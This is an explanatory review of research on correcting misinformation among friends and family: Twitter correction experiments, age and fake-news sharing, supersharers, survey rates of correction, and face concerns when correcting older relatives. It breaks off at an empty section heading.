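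A reply to a correction may be angry, so Margolin, Hannak and Weber went on to study whether people accepted corrections. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2017), they isolated 229 exchanges from 2012 to 2014 in which one user posted a falsehood, another corrected it and the first replied. People accepted 73% of corrections from friends and 39% of those from strangers. According to a press release from Cornell University, where Margolin teaches, people were more than twice as likely to accept a correction from a mutual follower, but the ratio of these percentages is 1.9. The share of corrections that users ignored is also 73%, by coincidence.

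The acceptance figures count only people who replied, and who replies may depend on whether the corrector is a friend. Someone persuaded by a friend will probably say thanks, while someone persuaded by a stranger has little reason to write back. People who disagree may argue with either. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if friends and strangers each corrected 100 people and persuaded exactly half of them.

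| Response | Corrected by a friend | Corrected by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, and says so | 30 | 7 |
| Persuaded, stays silent | 20 | 43 |
| Unpersuaded, and argues | 11 | 11 |
| Unpersuaded, stays silent | 39 | 39 |
| Acceptance among those who reply | 73% | 39% |

Even if friends and strangers were equally persuasive, politeness alone could produce the published gap. The real difference in persuasion could be anywhere from zero to larger than that gap, because nobody knows what the silent users thought. Margolin told Poynter that the data covered only people who were willing to state that they were wrong. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a silent user had rejected the correction or had never seen it.

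The 73% acceptance rate among friends also covers only corrections that got a reply. If about 27% of corrections get one, then even at that rate only about a fifth of all corrections would end with the sharer openly agreeing.

Friends also choose whom to correct and about what. Someone who knows that an acquaintance gets angry about immigration can avoid that subject and correct him about a celebrity instead. A stranger who searches out false posts doesn't know this and may be looking for a fight. Hannak and colleagues found that most fact-checking took place between conservatives and liberals, who had few friendships with each other. Friends corrected each other mainly at the edges of the network and in a cluster devoted to popular culture. According to Cornell's release, people accept corrections of political rumours less often than corrections of other rumours, so friends' corrections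 could seem more effective because of their subject rather than the friendship. But the release also says that corrections from followers did better even on political topics, which suggests that subject is only part of the explanation.

Margolin's explanation is that people do not want to look foolish in front of their friends and care less what strangers think. That would explain why they admit a mistake, but they could do so without changing their minds. The same wish to save face could also make an uncle refuse to admit a mistake in front of his nephews.

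*Peer correction of misinformation on social media* (2023), a survey that questioned the same people more than once, found that those who corrected close ties were more likely to report a successful experience. But these are the correctors' own accounts, and a relative may say "oh, I see" just to end an awkward conversation, which the corrector will then remember as a success.

### A follow assigned at random

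Martel and colleagues avoided the problem of friends choosing whom to correct by using random assignment in an experiment on Twitter. They built 12 automated accounts that looked human, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and found users who had shared one of 11 false political articles. They randomly assigned which account corrected each user, and whether that account followed the user and liked three of their tweets a day earlier. Each correction was a polite public reply with a link to Snopes, and the researchers delivered 1,456 of them.

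Among users whose politics matched the account's, the follow and the likes raised the share who engaged with the correction in any way by 6.6 percentage points. Most of the measured increase came from responses that resisted the correction, which rose by 5.2 points, while signs of acceptance rose by 1.4 points. The true change in acceptance could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 6, and the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed. The study measured whether people reacted, and the paper warns that this is no substitute for measuring whether the correction worked.

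Being followed by the account seems to have annoyed users of the opposite party. The researchers could not deliver 18% of the corrections to this group, compared with 4% to 6% in the others, probably because many of these users blocked the account as soon as it followed them. Shared politics made no measurable difference on its own. This is compatible with the finding from India and Pakistan that people prefer to pass on debunks from like-minded contacts, since answering a correction and forwarding one are different acts.

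Two follow-up surveys, with 808 and 948 participants, asked people to imagine such a correction. The share who said they would reply was 8 to 10 percentage points higher with a prior follow. A third survey, of 1,606 people, examined why. Participants felt more obliged to answer an account that had followed them, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whether the account had disputed their article or merely recommended another one. So the follow seems to work through ordinary politeness, which applies to messages in general and not specifically to corrections.

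Mosleh argues in *Social Ties More Effective Than Shared Politics in Garnering Engagement* (Martel and Mosleh, 2025) that a reply is better than silence, even if it starts with disagreement, because a longer discussion may change beliefs more durably. This is plausible for the person corrected, but the experiment did not follow the discussions to test it. It is less plausible for onlookers, because after a hostile reply the correction would lose the advantage of being the latest message.

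### What corrected people share next

*Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* comes from the same Twitter experiment, so it does not provide independent evidence. It found that people's retweets got only slightly worse after a correction. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, over the next 24 hours the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%, and the language in their retweets became about 3% more toxic. The tweets people wrote themselves did not get worse, so the researchers attribute the decline to distraction, since users take time over their own tweets and very little over a retweet.

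The effects were slightly larger when the corrector belonged to the user's own party, so a sympathetic source did not prevent them. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that embarrassment may distract people. Embarrassment should be stronger among people whose opinion the sharer values. If Rand is right, a correction in front of the whole family could leave an uncle less careful for the rest of the evening than a stranger's reply would, though nobody has tested this.

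Newer data on X's public notes are less alarming but still not encouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that people whose posts had received notes posted less misleading content later. One of its analyses tracked 7,177 accounts week by week around their first correction, a much longer period than 24 hours. A note is even less like a friend than an automated account is, since users cannot write back to its text, according to *Corrective or Backfire* (2024). But neither study supports the hope that correcting someone once makes them more careful in general, so a niece who succeeds with the flood video should expect to have to correct the next one too.

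### Can a follow stand in for family?

A follow on X is a poor substitute for kinship, but mutual followers, like relatives, are answerable to each other. Hannak and colleagues chose mutual following for that reason, though they said it need not reflect an offline relationship. Celebrities on Twitter, for example, often follow back people they have never met.

The one-way follow in Martel and colleagues' experiment is weaker still. An automated account created it in a moment, and the user could end it as quickly by blocking the account. A niece who corrects her uncle already has a relationship with him, and neither can easily leave it. Relatives probably already feel whatever obligation to reply a follow produces, so the experiment may be less useful for understanding families than for understanding how strangers could get people to listen.

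Friends and strangers also differ in their rank relative to the person they correct. Hannak and colleagues found that friends who corrected each other had audiences of similar size, while strangers and one-way followers usually corrected people far more popular than themselves. Mutual followers on Twitter are therefore mostly equals, and the data contain no good match for an uncle and his niece, who are close but unequal. Some Nigerian participants in the Shorenstein Center's interviews said that correcting one's seniors went against their culture.

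The experiments with imagined messages come closer to the family setting because participants could picture a particular person. But Pasquetto and colleagues grouped close friends with relatives, and Wang and Kashian asked only about friends. None of this evidence can show whether a brother's correction works differently from a best friend's.

Researchers could settle such questions with records from real chats if those chats contained enough corrections. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) identified 275 items of misinformation in WhatsApp groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia, many of which professional fact-checkers had already debunked. It found at most one correction by a group member in each country.

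## Records of who shares false content, by age

Many people think of older adults as the ones who fall for fake news, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*. Surveys are a weak test of this belief because people may misremember what they shared or prefer not to admit it. Three research teams instead matched the ages of Americans to records of what those people posted during a presidential election. All three counted links to fake-news sites, which present false or unchecked stories as news.

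### Facebook in 2016

Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, combined a survey with Facebook data. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign, of whom 2,711 said they used Facebook. After the election it asked them for temporary access to their profiles, which provided usable data for 1,191 people. The researchers then checked the links these people had posted against lists of fake-news sites that journalists and academics had compiled.

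More than nine in ten had posted no such link. Of the 101 people who had, 63 had posted only one.

Users over 65 posted an average of 0.75 links to fake-news sites, compared with 0.26 in the next oldest group. The often repeated claim that they shared seven times as many comes from a statistical model that compares them with the youngest group, aged 18 to 29, holding ideology, education and the total number of links posted constant. The model's estimate is 6.7, but its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 29. With a different list of fake-news sites, the ratio was between three and four. It is safer to say that the oldest users shared several times as many.

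A few people did most of the sharing. The counts that Guess and colleagues published imply that 13 people, who each posted five or more links, accounted for between half and 70% of the total. A group's average therefore depends heavily on whether the group happens to include one or two of them, and it is a poor guide to how much a typical pensioner shared.

Half of the Facebook users refused access to their profiles, and those who agreed were somewhat more engaged in politics. The researchers could not see posts that people had already deleted. They counted only links to listed sites, so their data would not have included false images uploaded directly or anything sent in a private message.

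### The heaviest sharers on Twitter

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, linked voter registration records to 16,442 Twitter accounts. They found that 0.1% of the accounts posted 79.8% of the links to fake-news sites. Borenstein (2019) reported for the Associated Press that this was 16 accounts. The researchers excluded these "supersharers" before analyzing age. Among everyone else, older people had a higher proportion of fake news in their feeds, whatever their politics. They were also more likely to post it, but the effect of age on posting was small.

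The two studies measured sharing differently, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the Facebook one. Grinberg and colleagues recorded whether a person had ever posted a link to a fake-news site, and they compared people who had seen similar amounts of fake news. Guess and colleagues counted how many such links each person posted but had no record of what appeared in anyone's feed, so older Facebook users may have shared more fake news partly because they saw more of it.

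*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024), a larger study of the 2020 election, followed 664,391 registered voters and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the fake-news links. These supersharers were 58.2 years old on average, 17 years above the average for the whole panel, and many were middle-aged rather than elderly. Women made up 59% of the group. An estimated 7.1% of the accounts at most were bots. Three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, so much of this content came from people repeatedly retweeting by hand.

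About 5% of the voters followed a supersharer directly. Supersharers supplied 24% of the fake news that the average follower could see from the accounts they followed, and were the only source for 11% of followers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues think supersharers probably know some of their followers offline. A family group with one such member could get most of its false content from that person.

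But even supersharers mostly posted links to sites that weren't fake-news sites. The average supersharer posted 15.9 political links a day, of which 2.8, or about 18%, led to fake-news sites. Some of the others may have been misleading too, but a relative who dismissed everything such a person sent would probably reject accurate content more often than false content.

### Beyond American elections

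*Who shares fake news on social media?* describes an experiment in which social media users in six sub-Saharan African countries saw an article falsely claiming that a vaccine causes infertility. Of these, 13.8% shared it on Facebook, far fewer than said they would. The paper contrasts this with the 8.5% of Americans who shared any fake news in 2016, but the two rates are not really comparable, because the African participants were shown the article while the Americans had to come across such stories themselves. The gap between intended and actual sharing is a reason to trust records over surveys when comparing age groups.

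Other research suggests that older Americans are also exposed to more fake news outside Twitter. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* cites a study by Allen and others that tracked phone, computer and television use for nearly three years and found that older people consumed substantially more fake news.

The American records are also about ten years old. Someone who was 65 in 2016 is now about 75, and today's 65-year-olds were then in the group that averaged 0.26 links. Data from a single election cannot show whether older users shared more because they were new to social media or because of ageing itself. The age gap should shrink as more experienced generations reach retirement if inexperience was the cause, but should persist if ageing was.

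### Better judges who share more

Older people are usually better than younger people at judging whether headlines are true, which is evidence against the idea that they share more false stories because they cannot recognise them. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the original data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true or false. It measured discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, separately from a general tendency to answer "false". Older participants scored higher on both, so they were better at recognising false headlines than true ones.

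The researchers illustrated their results with three age bands, the oldest of which ran from 48 to 88, so the pattern may not hold at the oldest ages. ScienceDaily's *Aging and fake news* reports that University of Florida researchers found that older adults, except the "oldest old", were no more likely than younger ones to fall for fake news.

*Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* reports that in Ireland, Spain, the UK and the US, older people were less likely to believe false claims about the virus, but in Mexico they were slightly more likely to. The study measured belief, so it does not show who shared the claims.

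Headline tests are easier than everyday life in some ways. Participants know that some items are false, and in most of the experiments half the items were false, a much higher proportion than people meet online. Sultan and colleagues also warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. This cannot fully explain the contradiction, because Guess and colleagues also recruited their participants through an online polling firm. Headline tests also don't show whether older people would do as well with generated images.

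### Why older people might share more

People who are good at judging each item can still share more false ones if they see many more. Grinberg and colleagues found that when one person's feed contained ten times as many political links as another's, the proportion from fake-news sites was about twice as high. The first person's feed therefore contained about 20 times as many fake-news links. Even if that person were half as likely to share any one of them, they would share ten times as many.

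This would explain the contradiction if older people follow politics more closely, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest that supersharers may be older partly because older people participate more in politics. But Guess and colleagues found that age did not predict how much hard news people shared on Facebook. If older users were simply more interested in politics, they should have shared more genuine news too.

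Strong party loyalty could resolve this, since it would lead people to share stories that favour their side rather than news in general. In McLaughlin (2026), *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans*, Guilherme Ramos of the Rochester Institute of Technology says that adults over 55 in his study of written news were more inclined than younger people to believe and share stories that helped their own party. Guess and colleagues controlled for ideology and party, and the age gap remained. But their model assumed that a given political position affects sharing equally at every age, which Ramos disputes.

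Weak digital skills are another possible explanation. Guess and colleagues suggest that many Americans now in their sixties or older never learned to judge which sites are trustworthy. Headline experiments would miss this problem because participants don't have to work out where an item came from or whether it is an advertisement. But the study had no measure of the Facebook users' digital skills, so this remains a plausible guess. Training older adults in these skills tests this explanation more directly.

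Older people may also share for social reasons. Brashier and Schacter (2020), in *Older people spread more fake news*, urge older readers to be sceptical even when a story comes from a trusted friend. Their review, *Aging in an Era of Fake News*, says that people in late adulthood tend to be more trusting, find it harder to detect lies and put less emphasis on accuracy when they communicate. Someone who cares more about staying in touch than about accuracy could pass on a story they would have doubted in a test. Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, cite some evidence for this from Zhou and others, who found that older adults shared false health stories even after a prompt to think about accuracy. The prompt should have helped if they had merely forgotten to consider whether the stories were true. However, a small experiment, *Narrative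 elaboration makes misinformation and corrective information regarding COVID-19 more believable*, found no link between age and willingness to share false claims.

Trust in friends would also explain why older people do well in experiments, where the headlines don't come from anyone they know. Guess and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on people's friends or feeds. If the explanation is right, an uncle who believes a story because a friend sent it may also believe a correction because his niece sent it.

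Repetition makes a false claim seem more true, and in Kemp and colleagues' first experiment this effect was no larger in older people than in younger people, although psychologists have suspected that it is. The researchers showed 102 people aged 18 to 29 and 102 aged 65 to 75 some false headlines once and others three times, then asked how accurate they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the younger group's average rating from 3.54 to 3.72 and the older group's from 3.11 to 3.23. On average, older people rated headlines they had seen three times as less accurate than younger people rated headlines they had seen once. Repetition could still affect older people more outside the laboratory if their feeds repeat false stories more often.

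Of the explanations, cognitive decline fits the evidence least well, though it is the most intuitive. *Aging in an Era of Fake News* acknowledges that older adults forget where they learned things, but decades of knowledge help them judge claims. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, Sultan gives a similar reason for their good results in judging headlines. The average supersharer was also only 58. Decline may affect the very old, but greater exposure and different reasons for sharing can better explain why people who judge headlines well still share more false ones.

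### How long a correction lasts

Forgetting the source of a claim matters more after a correction than before it, because a person who remembers a rumour but forgets that someone refuted it may come to believe it again.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested this on 109 Australians aged 50 to 87, all of whom had scored in the normal range on a cognitive screening test. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect* describes the materials as 20 common myths, such as that ostriches bury their heads when frightened, and 20 facts, such as that dogs should not eat chocolate. The experiment had four steps:

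1. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers told them which statements were true and which were false.
3. For some statements they gave only this verdict, and for others they added a short explanation.
4. Participants rated the statements again. Some did so immediately, others after half an hour, one week or three weeks.

Older people's average belief in the myths fell sharply from 5.9 after the corrections, so they did accept that they had been wrong. Their belief crept back up between half an hour and one week later, but after three weeks it was still below its starting point. Their belief in the facts stayed steady for a week, then also began to drift.

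Swire and colleagues explain the difference between myths and facts by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Familiarity is automatic and lasts well, while remembering that a statement was labelled false takes effort and fades. Both kinds of memory lead to the right answer for a fact, but once people forget that a myth was labelled false, its familiarity makes it seem true. Undergraduates in their other experiment showed the same pattern over a week, so it is not limited to older people.

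People over 65 held on to their corrected beliefs less well than those aged 50 to 64. Explaining a correction had a lasting advantage over simply saying whether a claim was true for people aged 50 to 64, but not for the over-65s. The evidence for this is thin, because the study split 109 people across four delays and two age groups, leaving about 14 in each combination. The over-65s believed the myths more after correction, but the analysis did not establish that this gap grew with time, as it should if older people forget corrections faster.

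Kemp and colleagues found a smaller difference. Their participants first saw false headlines. They then read accurate headlines on the same subjects and said which ones corrected something they had read earlier. The two age groups did this about equally well. About two days later, participants said which stories had involved a correction. The table shows how often they answered yes for false headlines they had seen once and for true headlines that nobody had corrected. In the first experiment they chose among headlines on the screen, and in the second they recalled the details unaided.

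| Group | Corrected story | Story that was true all along |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, first experiment | 77% | 26% |
| Older, first experiment | 82% | 40% |
| Younger, second experiment | 64% | 9% |
| Older, second experiment | 74% | 23% |

Older participants remembered the real corrections at least as often as younger ones, but they also recalled many more corrections that had never happened. An older relative might therefore recall hearing that a true story was fake, which would have the same effect as a miscorrection. In these experiments, however, the age groups did not differ in the gap between their accuracy ratings for true details they remembered and for false details they mistook for true.

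The two studies' results may differ because two days is a shorter test than three weeks. Kemp and colleagues also recruited from an online platform whose older members tend to be healthy and well educated. Their participants read what had really happened, while Swire and colleagues' participants sometimes learned only that a statement was false. The belief result is also limited because, according to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, memory studies of this kind measure belief only in the details that people retrieve. They therefore cannot show whether a correction increased belief in the rest.

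New false claims can also undo a correction. *One Dose Is Not Enough* found that accurate information about COVID-19 improved the judgements of both younger and older adults, but that their judgements worsened again after they saw more misinformation. For an uncle who regularly sees false stories in his feed, new misinformation may be a bigger problem than his memory.

### Whom to correct, and who might do it

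Age is a poor guide to which relatives need correcting. Sharing fake news was so rare overall that most older Facebook users probably shared none, while a few people of various ages, called supersharers, shared a great deal. A niece would do better to notice which relatives keep sending false items than to watch all the older ones. If her uncle shared as much as a supersharer, she could not realistically answer every false item. Nobody yet knows whether supersharers share false stories by mistake or on purpose, so her corrections might help the cousins who read them more than they help him.

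Older relatives may be useful correctors. If they judge written claims as well as the headline experiments suggest, an aunt who has followed politics for forty years may spot a false story that her niece believes. But older participants also tended to call true headlines false, so she should check before she speaks. In interviews reported in *How older adults manage misinformation and information overload*, older people said that they could easily recognise misinformation and worried more about its effect on those closest to them. On social media, however, older people seem less likely to notice corrections or make them, according to a study of 6,068 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and France cited in *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors*.

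A relative of the uncle's own generation could also correct him without contradicting an elder. A younger relative may still be better at tracing where a video came from, so the niece could find the evidence and the aunt could present it to him.

Anyone who corrects an older relative should expect to do it more than once. Swire and colleagues' results suggest repeating the correction after a week or so, when belief in a myth has begun to recover. They also suggest stating what is true as well as what is false, because belief in the facts lasted longer. For the flood video, that would mean telling the uncle that the flood in Nepal really happened but the footage was generated, then reminding him of both if he brings it up again.

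## Surveys of how often people correct friends and family

People who notice that a relative has posted something false often don't correct it. Most of what researchers know about how often people make such corrections comes from asking them to recall it. The surveys in this section recruited people from online panels instead of drawing random samples of the population, so their percentages are approximate, though most used quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the country.

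### What people do and what they think others should do

King, Phillips and Carley (2025), in *A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior*, asked how people's responses to misinformation depend on their relationship with the poster. In July and August 2024 they surveyed 1,010 American adults who used social media at least once a week, 93% of whom said they had seen misinformation there. Respondents said what they had done, and what people should do, when the poster was close to them (a close friend or family member), somewhat close (an acquaintance, colleague or member of the extended family) or not close (such as someone they did not know offline).

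The researchers graded the answers by effort. Ignoring the post counted as no effort. Reporting it, or unfollowing or blocking the person who shared it, counted as low effort. Sending a private message, commenting with a correction or posting the right information separately counted as high effort, so only this grade includes telling the sharer. For each kind of contact, respondents received the highest grade they had reached. The percentages below come from the counts in King (2025), *Effective and Practical Strategies for Combatting Misinformation*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same survey.

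| Who posted the misinformation | Respondents | Only ignored it | Made a high-effort response | Said people should make one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close contact | 148 | 35% | 52% | 78% |
| Somewhat close contact | 370 | 48% | 31% | 68% |
| Not a close contact | 880 | 53% | 23% | 43% |

People corrected close contacts most, but at every level of closeness, far fewer people had tried to correct someone than thought others should. The gap was 26 percentage points for close contacts, 37 for somewhat close ones and 20 for the rest. An uncle is extended family, so the niece's case falls in the middle row, where the gap is widest.

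The figure for close contacts is the least certain, because it comes from only 148 people and has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The three rows also describe partly different people. When King and colleagues compared the responses of the 122 people who had seen misinformation from both close and somewhat close contacts, they found that people made more effort with the close ones, though the evidence was weaker when the researchers added up all of a person's actions instead of taking the highest grade. Among the 327 who had seen it from both somewhat close contacts and people who were not close, they found no sign of more effort with the somewhat close contacts. People may therefore treat a distant relative's false post much as they treat a stranger's.

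King and colleagues suggest that people consider their own constraints, such as lack of time or fear of damaging a relationship, but overlook the same constraints on others. The actual gap is probably wider than the table shows, because someone who had answered a single false post counted as having made the effort, even if they had ignored dozens of others.

### The same answers can give different rates

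Surveys that ask about corrections of anyone, friend or stranger, produce a wide range of figures. In late March 2020, Bode and Vraga asked 1,072 Americans about the previous week. They reported in Good Authority that 34% had seen someone else being told they had shared misinformation about COVID-19, and that 23% had told someone so themselves. *Who reports witnessing and performing corrections on social media* (Tang, Vraga and colleagues, 2024) gives the rate of correcting others in that survey as 35%, which is higher because it counts only people who had seen misinformation.

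Tang and colleagues ran a larger survey in January and February 2021, with 6,068 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and France. They asked about corrections only if people had seen misinformation in the past month, as about 70% of the sample had. Roughly a quarter of those asked said they had corrected someone, or about one in six of everyone surveyed. Between 41.5% and 56.3% of those asked, depending on the country, had seen someone else corrected. The table compares these results with earlier ones that Tang and colleagues collected.

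| Place and year | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2016 | Would comment on fake news they read | 12% |
| US, 2017 | Had posted a fact-check | 15% |
| UK, 2018 | Recalled correcting someone who shared inaccurate news | 11% |
| Brazil, 2019 | Had corrected others on Facebook | 32% |
| US, March 2020 | Had corrected someone in the past week, among all respondents | 23% |
| US, March 2020 | The same, among those who had seen misinformation | 35% |
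| Four countries, early 2021 | Had corrected someone in the past month, among those who had seen misinformation | About 25% |

In the last two rows, a larger share of people reported making a correction in the past week than in the past month, although the longer period should give the higher figure. The first weeks of the pandemic may have been unusual, and Americans were the most likely of the four nationalities to report correcting others in 2021. Even so, the results of similar questions differ too much for any single percentage to be very reliable.

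People may correct each other more often in private chats than on public feeds. Ng and Neyazi (2023), in *Self- and Social Corrections on Instant Messaging Platforms*, cite research by Rossini and others that found WhatsApp users were more likely than Facebook users to correct people, be corrected and see corrections.

### Who speaks up

The strongest predictor of correcting others in the four-country survey was how often people saw misinformation. Each step up a four-point scale, from "never" to "often", roughly doubled the odds that they had corrected someone. Older people were less likely to have corrected others, and a 40-year age difference roughly halved the odds. People who were better educated, read more news online or had more extreme political views were more likely to correct others. Tang and colleagues warn that people at the political extremes are also more prone to believe conspiracy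 theories, so some of the corrections they reported may have been wrong.

People who approve of correction are not especially likely to practise it. In Bode and Vraga's 2020 survey, 68% agreed that people should respond when they see someone sharing misinformation, and 67% said that dealing with it was everyone's responsibility. Older people approved more but corrected less. King and colleagues also found that older Americans were more likely to favour a high-effort response. Support for such a response fell as education rose, but better-educated people in the four-country survey reported making more corrections. Bode and Vraga (2021) found that people who corrected others valued the practice no more than people who did not. A campaign to persuade families that correction is worthwhile would therefore mostly repeat what they already believe.

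Vijaykumar and colleagues found that WhatsApp users in Brazil aged 55 and over were less inclined to stay passive than younger ones, the opposite of what the four-country survey would suggest. The difference between approving of correction and doing it may explain this. The Brazilian users said how they would respond to a false message, which is closer to saying what people should do than reporting what they have done. The two surveys also covered different countries and kinds of platform, so other explanations are possible.

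On messaging apps, how often people correct each other seems to depend more on trust within the group than on whether its members are family. *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups* (Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,664 WhatsApp users in the US, Singapore and Turkey in August 2019. Respondents rated how often they corrected members who shared false news in the group they used most, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". They also rated how much they trusted the members and felt accepted by them.

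Each one-point increase in trust was associated with about 0.26 points more correcting on a five-point scale. People trusted groups of family or close friends about a third of a point more than other groups, which corresponds to only about 0.09 points more correcting. Apart from this link through trust, being in a family or close-friends group made no clear difference to correcting. People corrected slightly less in larger groups and slightly more in groups whose members shared their political views.

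Trust also had a smaller effect in the other direction. Members of trusted groups thought they were less likely to meet false information there, and people who saw less risk corrected less. In Kuru and colleagues' model, this offsets only about a tenth of the increase in correction associated with trust. The true reduction could be larger, because the survey asked only about correcting false news that people had noticed, and someone who expects nothing false from her family may fail to notice a fake video. The survey also took place at a single time, so it cannot show that trust causes correction. People may instead come to trust a group because its members correct each other without quarrelling.

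Ng and Neyazi interviewed 35 Singaporeans aged 21 to 25, chosen partly because earlier research suggested that young people were the most likely to correct misinformation. The most common reaction they described was to do nothing, mainly to avoid embarrassing the sender, although they were more willing to correct their own mistakes. All were university students or graduates, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common silence is. Still, they suggest that young, educated people, who seem likely to correct others according to the surveys, may say nothing to older relatives.

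### Why the reported rates are probably too high

People remember correcting someone more easily than they remember staying silent, because a reply takes thought and may start an argument, while scrolling past a post leaves little to recall. In a hypothetical case, a woman sees 20 false items from relatives in a year and corrects two, or 10%. If she later remembers both replies but only four of the items she ignored, she will think she corrected two out of six, or 33%. People would overestimate how often they correct others in this way whenever silence is easier to forget.

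Respondents may also want to look good by not admitting they stayed silent, since two thirds of people think that everyone should respond to misinformation. King and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They let people answer "I don't remember" and left those answers out of the effort scores. This was reasonable, but it may have removed more people who had scrolled past misinformation than people who had replied to it.

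Counting people instead of items inflates the rate further. In the four-country survey, someone who corrected one false post in a month and ignored 19 would answer "yes", as would someone who corrected all 20. The survey found that a quarter of people had made a correction, but people may have corrected only a few percent of the false items they saw.

Tang and colleagues expect that many of their respondents overestimated how often they correct others, because studies based on records of what people posted give much lower rates. One of the studies they cite, *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (Ma and Subrahmanian, 2023), collected 690,047 pairs of misinformation tweets and replies countering them. Even a low rate of correction can produce a total that large on a network of Twitter's size.

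*The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* measured correction in recorded discussions rather than relying on people's memories. It examined 144 threads in online mental-health communities, some led by peers and others by experts. Misinformation appeared in 113 threads, and someone corrected it in 29 of those (26%). There were 83 corrections for 401 statements containing misinformation, or about one for every five. Members of these communities come to discuss health, and some are experts, so they may correct each other more readily than relatives do.

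All the surveys also leave out falsehoods that respondents did not recognise. This matters especially for generated media, because someone who thinks a fake video is real will not report having ignored misinformation. King and colleagues asked about misinformation in general, and the other surveys date from 2016 to 2021, before convincing generated video was widely available. The surveys' correction rates could therefore be too high for a clip like the one of the Nepal flood.

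### How far corrections could lower belief overall

The overall effect of peer correction depends on how many false items receive a correction that people see, as well as on how much each correction achieves. A rough estimate multiplies the two:

overall fall in belief = share of false items corrected and seen × fall in belief per correction

For example, if people correct 20% of false items and each correction lowers belief by 10%, belief falls by only 2% overall (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02), because the other 80% of items keep their full effect.

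Measured values can replace both assumptions, although none comes from family chats. For the effect of each correction, Altay and colleagues' experiment in India found that corrections with a fact-check link lowered the average accuracy rating by 10.8%, the largest effect in the three countries they studied. For the share corrected, the table uses King and colleagues' figure for close contacts, the rate in the mental-health threads, and the study of viral WhatsApp content described earlier. Among 275 false items, that study found at most one correction by a group member in each of three countries. The table assumes that everyone sees each correction.

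| Source of the share corrected | Share | Overall fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above, with a 10% fall per correction | 20% | 2% |
| Americans who had ever made a high-effort response to a close contact | 52% | 5.6% |
| Mental-health threads | 26% | 2.8% |
| WhatsApp groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia | At most 1.1% | At most 0.1% |

The 5.6% figure is best read as an upper limit, because it is calculated as if everyone who had ever corrected a close contact always did so. The WhatsApp estimate comes from the most relevant kind of app, but it may be too low because records of group messages leave out private corrections, such as a niece's message to her uncle.

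The share of people who see a correction is the least well measured part of the calculation. Martel and colleagues note that Twitter users ignored most corrections. However, someone who does not answer a correction may still have read it. If only half of a family group read the niece's reply, each estimate in the table would halve.

Families also differ widely from the average. In a family where one member reliably corrects false items, belief in them might fall by about 10% among those who read the replies, but it would not fall in a family where nobody responds. The average benefit is the share of false items corrected multiplied by the effect of each correction, so doubling either would help equally. If the WhatsApp figure is even roughly right, there is far more room to increase the number of accurate corrections than to make each one more persuasive.

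## What correcting costs a relationship

People who keep quiet about a relative's false post often know it is false. When interviewers ask why they said nothing, they say they expected the relative to take offence and doubted that a correction would do enough good to justify a row. Interviews are a good way to learn what people fear and how they get around it, but a poor way to learn whether the fears come true, because the interviewers spoke only to people who had made a correction or decided against it, not to their relatives.

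### Face and respect

Correcting a relative can threaten what politeness researchers call "face", the public self-image that people claim and expect others to respect. A niece who tells her uncle that his flood video is fake implies that he is gullible or careless, and in a group chat she does so in front of his nephews. She also risks her own face, since she may come across as rude or superior.

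For *Facing Falsehoods* (2022), Malhotra and Pearce interviewed 26 people aged 18 to 26 in Delhi in the summer of 2020 about correcting older relatives on WhatsApp. *Izzat*, the Indian idea of face, covers honour, respect and reputation. It belongs to the family as well as the individual, so a young person who contradicts an elder can bring shame on her parents. One interviewee worried that distant relatives would blame his parents for how they had raised him. Another wanted to correct her aunt and uncle but asked their daughter to do it, because she feared they would complain to her parents about her disrespect.

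Interviewees corrected relatives much more freely when they were close to them. One young woman said she did not have to think before correcting her grandmother, and another told her mother to google things. With extended family, interviewees chose their words very carefully. An uncle is therefore hard to correct, because he has the status of an elder but is not as close as a parent.

A second interview study, also of 26 young urban Indians, asked when they chose not to correct misinformation. They avoided correcting falsehoods about politics or religion, and held back whenever they expected a quarrel. They felt people ought to correct misinformation but said few of their friends did. Because both studies had 26 interviewees, they may draw on the same interviews, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Malhotra and Pearce found their interviewees, who were well-off city-dwellers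 and heavy users of technology, through personal contacts. Poorer or rural families might be more or less strict about deference.

Deference also came up in the United States. Feng, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating How University Students in the United States Encounter and Deal With Misinformation*, interviewed 16 students and recent graduates about their private WhatsApp chats, and many feared that correcting older relatives would seem rude. All 16 used WhatsApp to talk to family or friends abroad, so their worries may reflect the customs of families in other countries more than those of Americans in general.

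### Keeping the peace

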